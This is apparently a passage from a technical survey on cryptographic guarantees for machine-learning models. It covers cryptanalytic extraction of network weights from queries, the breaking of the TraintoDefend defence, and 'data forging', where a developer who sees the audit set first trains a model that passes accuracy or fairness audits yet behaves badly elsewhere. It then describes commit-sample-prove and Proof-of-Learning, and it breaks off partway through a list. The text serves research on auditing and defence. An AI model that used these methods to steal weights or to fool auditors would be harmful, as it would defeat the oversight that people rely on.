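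They compare a neural network to a block cipher, a function $E_k$ that scrambles blocks of data under a secret key $k$. Cryptographers expect a cipher to protect its key even in a chosen-plaintext attack, where the attacker chooses what to encrypt and sees every result. A neural network is likewise a function $f_\theta$ with secret weights $\theta$. The weights correspond to the key, the queries to the chosen plaintexts, and extraction to key recovery. Both functions also alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones.

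A model's weights make a very long key. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, count 64 bits for each parameter, so a small network with 100,480 parameters has a key of about 6.4 million bits, while the longest AES key has 256 bits. The extra length gives little protection, because extraction attacks recover the weights piece by piece instead of guessing them all at once.

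As a security game, extraction runs as follows.

1. The challenger takes a trained network with weights $\theta$ and tells the attacker its architecture, meaning the number and sizes of its layers.
2. The attacker submits inputs of its choice and receives the network's answers. It can choose each input after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker outputs weights $\hat\theta$ and wins if the network they define is close enough to the original.

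Carlini and colleagues define "close enough" with two tolerances. Networks $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \leq \varepsilon\,\big] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

A developer's claim that its weights stay secret is testable only if the developer specifies $S$, $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the number of queries and the form of the answers.

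### Many files for one network

The third step asks for an equivalent network because the original weights are not unique. Suppose a toy version of the insurer's model takes the size of a claim, $x$, in thousands of dollars, and computes a risk score with two neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\; x - 1) \;-\; \max(0,\; 2x - 8).$$

The function $\max(0, t)$, called ReLU, is a common choice for the nonlinear step. The weights file lists each neuron's input weight, bias and output weight, so it reads $(1, -1, 3), (2, -8, -1)$. If the insurer swaps the neurons, the file reads $(2, -8, -1), (1, -1, 3)$. A claim of $x = 5$ scores $12 - 2 = 10$ with either file. Every other claim also gets the same score from both, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so no number of queries can show which file the insurer has.

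Rescaling has the same effect. Since $\max(0, 2x-8) = 2\max(0, x-4)$, the second neuron could equally be $(1, -4, -2)$. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add that one can merge identical neurons or delete those that have no effect on later layers. Reordering alone gives a layer of 256 distinct neurons about $10^{507}$ equivalent versions.

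A hash commitment, however, treats the original and swapped files as unrelated messages, so a rival who extracts an equivalent network still can't open the insurer's commitment. But the rival can commit to the copy under their own name, and a registry that checks only for exact copies of commitments won't detect it. Non-malleability doesn't prevent this either, because the rival derived the copy from the model's answers and never used the commitment.

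### Why the answers give the weights away

The graph of the toy model is flat up to $x = 1$, rises with slope 3 until $x = 4$, and then rises with slope 1. Each bend is where one neuron switches on, so the bend's position and the change in slope carry information about that neuron's weights. At $x = 4$ the slope changes by $-2$, which is the product of the second neuron's input and output weights. An attacker cannot tell from the bend alone whether the neuron is active above 4 or below it. This missing bit, called the neuron's sign, was a major obstacle for attackers.

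Larger ReLU networks behave the same way in many dimensions. They divide the input space into regions, act as a linear function within each region, and bend at the boundaries. Ciphers are designed to avoid this. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) explain in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that changing a single bit of a cipher's input significantly alters its nonlinear behaviour, and that designers guarantee such a change passes through many of the nonlinear components. In a ReLU network, a small enough change to the input usually has a purely linear effect. Ito and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons efficient extraction is possible.

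Whether the attacker can choose queries also matters a great deal. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem of Blum and Rivest that applies to an attacker who is only given a list of inputs and outputs. Even deciding whether some network with two layers and three neurons fits the list is NP-complete, so nobody is likely to find a method that is fast on every list. The theorem does not protect a model that answers queries the attacker chooses.

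Developers could hardly remove this weakness by adopting cipher designers' standards. A good cipher must not only resist key recovery but also produce outputs that an attacker can't tell from those of a random function. A model that met this standard would be useless, because an accurate model's answers follow patterns in the world that anyone may know. Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, even though that was their main aim. Model developers aim mainly for accuracy, so it would be very surprising if their networks happened to resist such attacks too.

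### What attackers have recovered

The 2020 attack recovered a network with 100,480 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, from about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about $2^{-25}$. In general, though, the method takes exponential time because it has to try every combination of signs within a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations.

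Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that search in 2023, recovering all the signs in a network with about 1.2 million parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that this experiment assumed the attacker already had the weights up to their signs, although many people read it as a complete extraction. In practice, the method for recovering those weights had stalled at around the third layer. Liu and colleagues fixed several of its faults and carried out the first end-to-end extraction in polynomial time, on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, with a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

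All these attacks need the network's exact numerical output. Many services return only a label, such as "approve" or "deny", and early papers on extraction described this as a defence. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this defence is unreliable, though their attack takes exponential time and their targets had at most four hidden neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, then gave a polynomial-time attack that uses only labels and applied it to a network with 935,370 parameters. But Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, note that this experiment relied on access to the network's gradients or internal states, and that its reported running time omitted the slowest step.

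The polynomial-time claim also has an exception. Ito and colleagues found that deeper networks contain neurons that are almost always active. An attacker may need exponentially many queries to see one switch off, and ignoring it spoils the recovery of later layers. Ito and colleagues therefore use the next layer to infer what these neurons contribute. The recovered network matches the original whenever these neurons are active, which is the case for all but a tiny fraction of inputs.

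In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo published the first attack to recover trained deep networks from labels alone, with no inside access at any step (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

The table lists what each experiment recovered and what help it had. In every case the attacker also knew the architecture.

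| Work | Target | Answers seen | Reported cost or result | Help beyond the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | One hidden layer of 128 neurons; 100,480 parameters | Full numerical output | About 3 million queries; under an hour | None reported |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Eight hidden layers of 256 neurons; about 1.2 million parameters | Full numerical output | 32 minutes on 256 cores, for the signs | Weights already known up to sign |
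| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Up to four hidden neurons; up to 100,000 parameters | Label | Several hours on one core | None reported |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Four hidden layers with 832 neurons in all; 935,370 parameters | Label | Polynomial time, with the slowest step not counted | Gradients or internal states |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | Full numerical output | Almost all weights | None reported |
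| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier | Label | About 2.1 billion queries; 12.65 hours | None reported |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label | Over 98% agreement | None reported |

Later work has repaired or overtaken the results from 2020 to 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers are also removing the remaining assumptions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the attacks to a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through at a reduced slope, and to services that return only the probabilities of the top few labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes practical attacks that recover the architecture along with the weights.

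Even so, these attacks are very far from extracting a frontier language model. The largest network in the table has about 1.2 million parameters, and the largest one recovered without inside help has about 100,000. The model in the *Sable* proof experiments has 32 billion, roughly 27,000 times as many as the largest in the table. The attacks also typically target networks that compute with 64-bit precision and accept arbitrary real numbers as inputs, which the attacker changes by tiny amounts. A language model takes words from a fixed vocabulary, usually computes at much lower precision, and often picks its output partly at random, and its attention layers are not piecewise linear. These differences block the published methods but do not prove that extraction is hard.

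### A defence that passed its first test

Past defences show that a failed attack proves little. In 2025, Kurian and Aysu published TraintoDefend, which adds a penalty during training so that chosen pairs of neurons learn similar weights. These neurons were meant to switch on together, so that an attacker could not tell their effects apart. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

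Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, examined why those attacks had failed. They found that neurons with similar weights need not switch together, and that the answers still contained the information about each neuron, but the existing attack had sorted it wrongly. With a better sorting rule, recovery of the protected layer, up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks they tested. Until then, TraintoDefend had been the only defence researchers still believed effective. Rounding the outputs had already failed against an attack adapted to it.

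Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how a scheme works and will adapt to it, and a fair extraction game must make the same assumption. Kurian and Aysu's 48-hour test showed only that an attack designed for ordinary networks did not work on theirs. Wu and colleagues' result is also limited, because they left out defences that operate while the service is running, such as query limits, filters for suspicious inputs and noise in the answers.

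### Copying the answers without the weights

Carlini and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that cryptanalysts consider a cipher broken if an attacker learns anything useful, even without the key, whereas extraction research of this kind counts only the recovery of actual parameters. It therefore tests only for the top rung on the ladder of breaks for signatures, which is key recovery. Anyone could forge signatures in the Ong–Schnorr–Shamir scheme without recovering the key, and a rival can similarly train a good imitation of a model on its answers without recovering the weights.

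The distinction also matters when reading experimental results, because a copy can give the right answers without having the right weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues showed this in *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026) by combining partial extraction with training on the original model's labels. In one case, they accepted weight directions for only 139 of 256 hidden neurons, and the signs they assigned were right about half the time, no better than chance. The finished copy still agreed with the original on 100% of the evaluation inputs, and a copy trained on labels without extraction did equally well. On inputs unlike the training data, the partly extracted copy's agreement fell to 43%.

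The reverse happened with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Biswas and colleagues accepted directions for 807 of its 832 hidden neurons, but the copy agreed with the original on only 58% of the evaluation inputs. Agreement on a test set therefore doesn't show that an attack recovered the parameters, and even a nearly complete set of directions may not produce a working copy.

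These figures do not measure what an outsider could achieve, because the experiments relied on privileged access to gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. For the CIFAR-10 network, the procedure accepted candidate directions by comparing them with the true ones, which no real attacker could do. In a separate test on the smaller network, removing one of these aids cut the number of accepted neurons from 142 to 24. Biswas and colleagues therefore call their work assisted extraction.

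The choice of $S$ in the definition of equivalence can affect who wins the game. If $S$ contains only ordinary insurance claims, an attacker may win with a trained imitation without recovering the weights, and that imitation would be good enough for a competitor who wants to offer the same service. If $S$ contains every possible input, an attacker with the same imitation would probably lose. A developer who wants to protect its business needs the game limited to ordinary claims, while one who wants to protect the weights themselves needs a game that compares parameters, after allowing for swaps and rescaling.

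### What the game tests when the weights are committed

The game so far has not used the commitment. Suppose the challenger also gives the attacker a commitment to the weights file, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. If the commitment is hiding and the proofs are zero-knowledge, these additions don't help the attacker. The argument has two steps.

We first replace the real proofs with ones made by the simulator, which never sees the weights. The attacker can't tell the difference, so its chance of success stays almost the same. Apart from the answers, the commitment is now the only thing the attacker sees that depends on the weights.

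The next step is to replace the commitment to the weights with a commitment to a file of zeros of the same length. If this noticeably reduced the attacker's success, a player could use the attacker to win the hiding game. The player would choose the weights, submit the weights file and the file of zeros as its two messages, and pass the challenger's commitment to the extraction attacker. Because the player chose the weights, it could answer all the attacker's queries and check whether the extraction worked. If it did, the player would guess that the commitment contained the weights. No feasible player can win the hiding game, so the attacker must do almost as well with the commitment to zeros.

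The extraction game therefore tests the query service, not the commitment. An insurer could use a perfectly hiding commitment and flawless proofs and still leak its weights through its answers, because both tools release the answers by design. Carlini and colleagues made the same point in 2020 about secure inference, in which a client and a provider jointly compute an answer without showing each other the input or the model. Secure inference does not hide what the predictions reveal, and they observed that work in this area often tacitly assumes they reveal very little.

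A failed extraction attack also doesn't show that the commitment is hiding, because an attacker who only sends queries never examines the commitment. For instance, a bare hash of an openly published model would reveal which model was committed, even if the query service withstood every extraction attack.

Proofs of inference may even make extraction slightly easier. A provider that suspects an attack can ordinarily return a few false answers, round its outputs or add noise. A provider that must prove each answer can't do this unless the rounding or noise is part of the computation it agreed to prove. The proofs also assure the attacker that all the answers came from the same weights, which the attacker would otherwise have to assume.

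The insurer's exposure depends on how it offers its service. The auditor learns only that the model passed. Each customer learns at most one bit, whether the insurer approved a claim, and has to file the claim to learn it. Nobody can file two billion claims, the scale of the label-only attack on LeNet-5. A public website that instantly returned an exact risk score for any numbers typed into it would be much closer to the oracle in the game. The insurer could use the same commitment and proof system in both cases, so a customer or shareholder can't judge from them how safe the weights are. To judge that, they would need to know who may query the model, how often, with what inputs, and how precise the answers are.

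## Can a proof about a committed model be valid and still mislead?

An insurer can pass an accuracy audit with a model that gets most new claims wrong, even when the commitment is binding, the zero-knowledge proof is sound and every signature is genuine. The insurer only needs to know the audit examples before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this in July 2026, in the study that supplied the insurance example. They had presented an earlier version at a 2025 workshop as *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*. The study is the most direct test so far of what a security game can reveal about claims made for a model.

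### The usual order of an audit

Luck and colleagues describe a broad class of published schemes that follow the same sequence as the insurer's example: a commitment, a zero-knowledge proof, a certificate, and then a proof with each answer. The important detail is that the auditor first draws an audit set, or picks a public one, and sends it to the developer, who commits to a model only afterwards.

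The proof can be about fairness instead of accuracy. A common fairness test uses the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between the rates at which the model approves claims from two groups, such as men and women.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a working version of this sequence around public benchmarks. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and proofs of the model's answers on the benchmark, and a customer can later challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced a particular answer. Because the benchmarks are public, the developer may have had the audit set for years before committing to any weights. South and colleagues warn that such an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

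Some schemes cover training as well. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer commits to its training data, proves that it trained the model honestly on that data, and then proves the result of the audit. The developer still chooses the data, as in *ZKBoost*.

### A game in which the developer sees the audit set first

An auditor tests the model on a finite set of examples but wants to know how it will behave on others. Luck and colleagues therefore distinguish the property the proof certifies from the property the auditor intends. In the insurer's case, the certified property might be an error of at most 5% on 1,000 audit examples, and the intended property an error of at most 5% across all the claims customers might file. They use a game to test whether a developer can achieve the certified property without the intended one.

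1. The challenger draws an audit set at random from the population.
2. The attacker, who is the developer, studies the audit set and outputs a model and a training dataset.
3. The attacker wins if the model passes the test on the audit set, lacks the intended property in the population, and serves the attacker's own purpose.

The attacker's purpose might be to deny more than 90% of claims. Requiring the attacker to achieve this purpose makes the game harder to win and ensures that a win would be useful to a real company.

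The game also assumes perfect cryptography, so the audit accepts exactly the models that pass the test. Soundness prevents the insurer from proving a false statement, but the statement here is true, because the model behind commitment $c$ does have an error of at most $t$ on this particular audit set. Binding prevents the insurer from swapping models after the audit, but the insurer doesn't need to, because the model it wants to deploy is the one that passed.

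Proving that the training was honest doesn't help either. The developer can use its knowledge of the audit set to shape the training data. An honest run of the standard training algorithm on this data then produces a model that behaves well on the audit examples and badly elsewhere. Luck and colleagues call this *data forging*. It resembles data poisoning, in which an outsider corrupts some of a developer's training data and the developer tries to defend against it. In data forging, the developer is the attacker and controls all the data, and the auditor has to defend against the attack without seeing the data or the model.

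Companies sometimes exploit what they know about an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, which regulators can search for fraudulent advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The platform then looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not started systematically filtering scams.

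### What happened in the experiments

Luck and colleagues mainly attacked decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree that can grow without limit can memorise individual examples. They proved that when a tree keeps growing until every branch ends in a single class, a developer who knows the audit set can make it classify every audit example correctly while denying practically everything else. With settings suited to the population, such a developer always wins the game, as long as a model that denies nearly everyone counts as inaccurate.

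The experiments used six standard datasets: ACSEmployment, Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit, and Communities & Crime. Each run held back 30% of the data to stand in for fresh cases, set aside 1,000 examples as the audit set (500 for the smaller German Credit dataset), and left the rest for training. Results were averaged over ten runs. The attacks targeted accuracy on all six datasets and fairness on three, with sex as the protected attribute.

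| Model and measure | On the audit set | On fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, accuracy (headline result) | Over 99% | Under 30% |
| Decision tree, demographic parity gap | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| Decision tree built to deny, denial rate on ACSEmployment | Close to the honest model's rate | Close to 100% |
| Decision tree built to deny, accuracy on ACSEmployment | Close to 100% | About 60% |
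| Neural network, accuracy on ACSEmployment | 88.82% | 69.83% |

A parity gap of 1, the largest possible, means the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The model built to deny is closest to the insurer's case. It is still right about 60% of the time on fresh data because "deny" is the correct answer for about 60% of that population. A customer told only that the model's real accuracy was 60% might think it mediocre and not realize that it denies almost everyone.

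Luck and colleagues also report that the attacks on accuracy and fairness work when the developer knows only a small part of the audit set. This evidence is harder to interpret because one experimental setting controls both how much of the audit set the developer knows and how much of its training data it deliberately mislabels, so the results don't separate the two effects.

The evidence for other kinds of model is preliminary, as Luck and colleagues acknowledge. A modified attack evaded accuracy audits of XGBoost models on three datasets, averaged over five runs, but the proof for single trees does not extend to them. They have no proof for neural networks either. They chose a shallow network with very wide layers to encourage memorisation, and tested it on artificial data with eight features and on ACSEmployment. The gap on ACSEmployment was 19 percentage points, compared with about 70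 in the headline result for trees, and the network's 88.82% accuracy on the audit set would have failed the insurer's 95% requirement. Large networks can memorise too, so the attack probably works on them in some form. But the study did not test a language model, so it doesn't show how badly one could behave while still passing an audit.

### Statistical tests on the training data

An auditor might try to detect data forging by checking whether the committed training data resembles the audit data. Researchers have proposed running such tests in zero knowledge to keep the data private. Luck and colleagues applied two standard tests to one feature at a time: Welch's $t$-test, which compares the averages of two samples, and Levene's test, which compares their spread.

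Neither test flagged any of the forged datasets, although at the usual 5% significance level an auditor would expect to flag about 5% of honest datasets by mistake. The forged data matched the audit set more closely than honest data did. For the ages of people with one of the two labels in ACSEmployment, the $t$-statistic, which is 0 for identical averages, was 0.65 for honest training data and 0.003 for forged data. An auditor might find such a close match suspicious. Luck and colleagues reply that a developer could settle for a looser match, at a higher risk of failing the audit.

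They also proved that a developer can construct forged data that passes Welch's test on every feature, at any significance level. A more general theorem covers any measure, such as an average or standard deviation, that can be approximated from a histogram of the data and that no single record changes much. The theorem does not cover every possible test. Whether some other test would work is an open question, though Luck and colleagues doubt it.

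### A privacy certificate with no audit set

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. More noise gives more privacy but makes the model less useful, so developers are tempted to add too little. Confidential-DPproof, a scheme by Shamsabadi and colleagues, lets a developer prove in zero knowledge that it ran the noisy training algorithm correctly on its committed data.

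The amount of noise needed for privacy depends on how much the model could change if one record changed. The noise protects people as intended only if each person has no more influence on the dataset than the analysis assumes. A developer who controls the dataset can violate this assumption for people whose privacy it wants to weaken. The proof of training is still valid, but the certificate overstates those people's privacy. The developer needs no advance knowledge of the audit, because this certificate involves no audit set.

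This also makes the problem harder to repair, because the auditor has no examples to replace with fresh ones. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, and the developer could then prove that every training record carries a different person's signature. The forgery game would then be relevant again, because the developer does not hold these people's keys. Nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently, or proved that it would stop data forging in general. The next section covers whether a proof of training can bind a developer at all when the auditor checks it only approximately.

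### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine schemes from security and machine learning venues and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. In most cases, whether a scheme was vulnerable depended on whether the developer had to commit before learning which data the auditor would use.

Confidential-DPproof, Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA are all vulnerable as published. Confidential-PROFITT, which certifies the fairness of decision trees, measures fairness on data that the developer chooses and assumes that the developer commits to it honestly. In P2NIA, the developer supplies the audit data, as synthetic records based on its own training data, along with the model's predictions. The developer could misreport the predictions, and even if proofs of training and inference were added, it would still know the audit set in advance.

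Zhang and colleagues' scheme for decision trees, zkCNN for image classifiers, and ezDPS for an older type of classifier are also vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, which all three papers mention as a possible use. The zkCNN and ezDPS papers do not define security for their proofs of accuracy, so it is unclear exactly what those proofs guarantee.

The remaining three resist the attack in different ways. In a 2022 scheme by Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to its model and the client to a test set before the client reveals the test set. Both sides also put down deposits, and the developer loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. FairProof gives each client a certificate for its own case, so it needs no shared audit set, but it guarantees nothing before deployment. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) keeps checking fairness on clients' actual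 queries. Its initial certificate is vulnerable if the developer supplies the data for it, but the later checks are not.

Luck and colleagues present these nine schemes as illustrations of the field, not as a complete survey. Some of the criticism concerns their own earlier work. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote the papers on Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof, and Olive Franzese-McLaughlin co-wrote *OATH*. They also stress that the earlier constructions are not technically incorrect. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, define soundness to mean that a developer cannot prove a false accuracy figure for a committed tree on a given dataset. Data forging doesn't contradict that, because the definition doesn't cover any other dataset.

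### Commit first, sample afterwards

The repair changes the order of the steps, and Luck and colleagues call it *commit-sample-prove*.

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh audit set at random from the population and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on this set.

The developer can study the audit set, but by then it can no longer change the model. The audit now depends on binding, because a developer that could open its commitment to a second model could fit that model to the audit set. Kang and colleagues already put the commitment before the release of the audit set in 2022. Luck and colleagues add a definition of what this order should achieve and a proof that it meets the definition.

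The definition has to allow for luck in the sampling. Let $\ell(h)$ be the true error of model $h$, the probability that it is wrong about a random member of the population, and let $\hat\ell(h)$ be its error on the audit set. The two will rarely be equal, so the scheme uses three thresholds, separated by a margin $\delta$.

- A model has the intended property if $\ell(h) \leq t$.
- A model passes the test if $\hat\ell(h) \leq t + \delta$.
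- A model has the *relaxed* property if $\ell(h) \leq t + 2\delta$.

The scheme is complete if a model with the intended property nearly always passes. It has *relaxed knowledge soundness* if, except with a small probability, a developer who passes must hold a model that matches the commitment and has the relaxed property. As with ordinary knowledge soundness, the precise definition uses an extractor, an efficient program that can run and rewind the developer's side of the protocol to obtain the model. If the auditor accepts with probability $p$, the extractor must succeed with probability at least $p - \kappa'$, where $\kappa'$ is the permitted error. The extractor also succeeds if it finds two different openings of the commitment, which no developer can feasibly produce if the commitment is binding.

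In the theorem, $\kappa'$ is the sum of the zero-knowledge proof's knowledge error and the highest probability that a model without the relaxed property passes the test on a fresh audit set.

The proof is a reduction with a statistical step. The extractor obtains a model from one run of the protocol, then reruns the developer from just after it committed, with new audit sets, until it obtains a model that passes again. If the two models differ, the developer has opened one commitment in two ways, which breaks binding. If they are the same, that model was fixed before the auditor drew the second audit set and still passed, which a model without the relaxed property rarely does.

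The theorem holds for any test and any property that are close enough in this sense. It also holds for any suitable commitment and proof system, so zkCNN, ezDPS, and Zhang and colleagues' proofs for decision trees can each serve as the last step of the repaired protocol. Confidential-PROFITT would need further analysis, because it also checks fairness at points inside the tree.

### What the repaired certificate guarantees

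For accuracy, the probability that an audit set misleads the auditor comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples. For any model fixed in advance and an audit set of $n$ examples,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\ell(h) - \ell(h)| \geq \delta\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

The inequality applies only if the developer fixes $h$ before seeing the examples. If the developer picks $h$ afterwards, the examples are no longer independent tests of it.

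With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the exponent is $-2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.0004 = -8$, so the bound is $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.0007. With a threshold of $t = 0.05$, the insurer passes if its model gets at most 7% of the audit examples wrong. The probability that a model with a true error of 5% or less fails is at most 0.07%, and the same bound applies to a model with a true error above 9% passing.

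The certificate therefore guarantees a true error of at most 9%, although the threshold was 5%. A model with a true error between 5% and 9% may pass or fail. An auditor who needs to guarantee 5% could set $t$ at 1% and pass models that get up to 3% of the examples wrong. But then developers could be confident of passing only if their models had a true error of 1% or less. The auditor could instead use more examples, as the table shows for $t = 0.05$.

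| Audit examples | Margin $\delta$ | Bound on the chance of a misleading sample | True error the certificate rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.90 | Above 9%, but with almost no confidence |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.0007 | Above 17.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0007 | Above 9% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | Above 7% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Audit sets of 1,000, the size used in the experiments, would give only a weak guarantee even if the developer committed first.

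A failure probability of 0.0007 would also be far too high for a commitment or signature scheme. It applies to a single attempt. If an auditor let a developer submit 1,000 bad models, each against a fresh audit set, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 49%. Auditors should limit and record repeated attempts. They can also use a larger audit set, since the bound falls exponentially with $n$. With the same margin of 0.02, about 35,500 examples reduce the bound to $2^{-40}$, the limit that Song set for false proofs of inference.

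For fairness, the corresponding bound is $4e^{-2n_{\min}\delta^2}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of audit examples from the smaller group, and the certificate guarantees a parity gap of at most $t + 4\delta$. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, a random audit set of 10,000 contains only about 1,000 of its members. With a margin of $\delta = 0.02$, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The auditor would need about 100,000 examples, or a way to sample the smaller group directly.

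All these guarantees concern averages over the population the auditor sampled. They provide little assurance about behaviour that only very rare inputs trigger (discussed in a later section) or about customers who differ from that population.

### What fresh examples cost

The developer usually learns the audit set during the audit, so the auditor cannot safely use it again. For the insurer, a fresh audit set might require 10,000 new claims, with the correct decision worked out for each. Luck and colleagues conclude that secure audits are unlikely to be possible with public test sets, or with reused ones that the developer has largely seen. They suggest either hiding the audit data from the developer with secure multi-party computation or auditing continuously on customers' real queries.

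Proving also takes longer with more examples. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds to prove one answer from a small image classifier and 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters. At those speeds, running 10,000 proofs one after another would take under nine hours for the image classifier and about 322 days for the language model. Newer systems are far faster, so collecting and labelling the data may well become the larger expense.

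Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) asked how much of this work the auditor can pass on to the developer in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. The developer evaluates the model on the whole sample, and the auditor rechecks only a few of the results, chosen so that a false total would probably show up. The auditor then needs on the order of $1/g$ evaluations instead of $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the gap between the error rates that should pass and those that should fail ($2\delta$ in the example above). For $g = 0.04$, that is 25 instead of 625, before constant factors.

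Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor still needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh examples, however long it interacts with the developer, unless the true rate is close to 0 or 1. The developer can therefore do most of the labelling and testing, but the auditor must collect the examples itself.

The auditor can avoid this by using synthetic data. The auditor and developer fix the model, the test and a public program that generates examples, and then wait for a random value that neither controls, such as the result of a lottery. The program uses that value to generate the audit set. The developer runs the model on it once, and any number of auditors can check the results with little computation. The model is still fixed before anyone knows the examples.

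The resulting certificate applies only to the synthetic population. If the synthetic and real populations differ by at most $\tau$ in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event), the model's error rates on the two can differ by up to $\tau$. Rates within a small group can differ much more. For a group with a share $\beta$ of the synthetic population, Couteau and colleagues give a bound of $2\tau/(\beta - \tau)$. With $\tau = 0.02$ and a group that makes up 10%, the bound is 0.5, so if the certified approval rate for that group is 80%, the bound allows a real rate as low as 30%. Their protocols do not measure $\tau$, and measuring it may take a lot of real data.

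The insurer and the auditor may also disagree about which claims deserve approval. Couteau and colleagues show that an audit can still work if the gap $g$ is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides label 1% of claims differently, the effective gap falls from 0.04 to 0.02, and the audit needs about four times as many examples.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's choice of examples from a developer that might falsify its answers during the audit while leaving its model unchanged. On an audit set of 400 people, half from each group, two false answers can be enough to hide a parity gap that is one percentage point over the limit. In their protocol, the developer has to label a much larger set of examples and keep those labels fixed. The auditor then retrieves the labels of a random subset using *private information retrieval*, which lets someone read entries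 in a database without revealing which ones. The auditor already knows the model's real labels for a few of the examples, and catches the developer if any of those labels has changed.

By their calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubles the chance of catching a developer that hides half its unfairness. The improvement may be smaller, because the theorem behind these figures gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass with high probability, but does not rule out passing with fewer. The developer still has to commit to its model first, even if the choice is hidden. It knows all the candidates, so if it can still change its model at that point, none of them is a fresh example.

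*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) instead certifies a property of the model and its training data that is meant to indicate how well the model will do on new cases. It assumes that the training data is authentic, an assumption that data forging violates. It relies on trusted sources, outside authentication or additional proofs to establish authenticity.

Each of these certificates covers one fixed model. If the insurer retrains its model every month, it needs a new commitment and certificate each time. With commit-sample-prove, the auditor also has to find another 10,000 claims the insurer has never seen for each new certificate.

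## Can a record of training or inference bind a developer if it is checked only approximately?

An auditor who doubts the insurer's account of how it trained its model could repeat the training and compare the weights. The weights would not match, even if the insurer had told the truth. Graphics chips add up long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and because computers round after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different total. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so these differences build up over thousands of steps. The auditor therefore has to accept weights that are close to its own, and someone has to decide how large a difference to allow.

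### Checkpoints and a threshold

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the best-known scheme of this kind. A company could use it to show that it trained a disputed model itself, and a developer that rents other people's machines could use it to check that the machines did the training.

At each training step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out how the weights should change to reduce the model's error on them, and moves the weights a little in that direction:

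$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, g(W_t, B_t).$$

Here $W_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, $g$ is the gradient averaged over the batch (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and $\eta$ is the step size. The developer's record contains the weights at every $k$-th step (checkpoints), the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as $\eta$. The developer encrypts the record under the verifier's public key so that nobody else can copy it, then signs and publishes it.

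1. It checks that the first checkpoint looks like a fresh random start, or that it comes with a valid record of its own.
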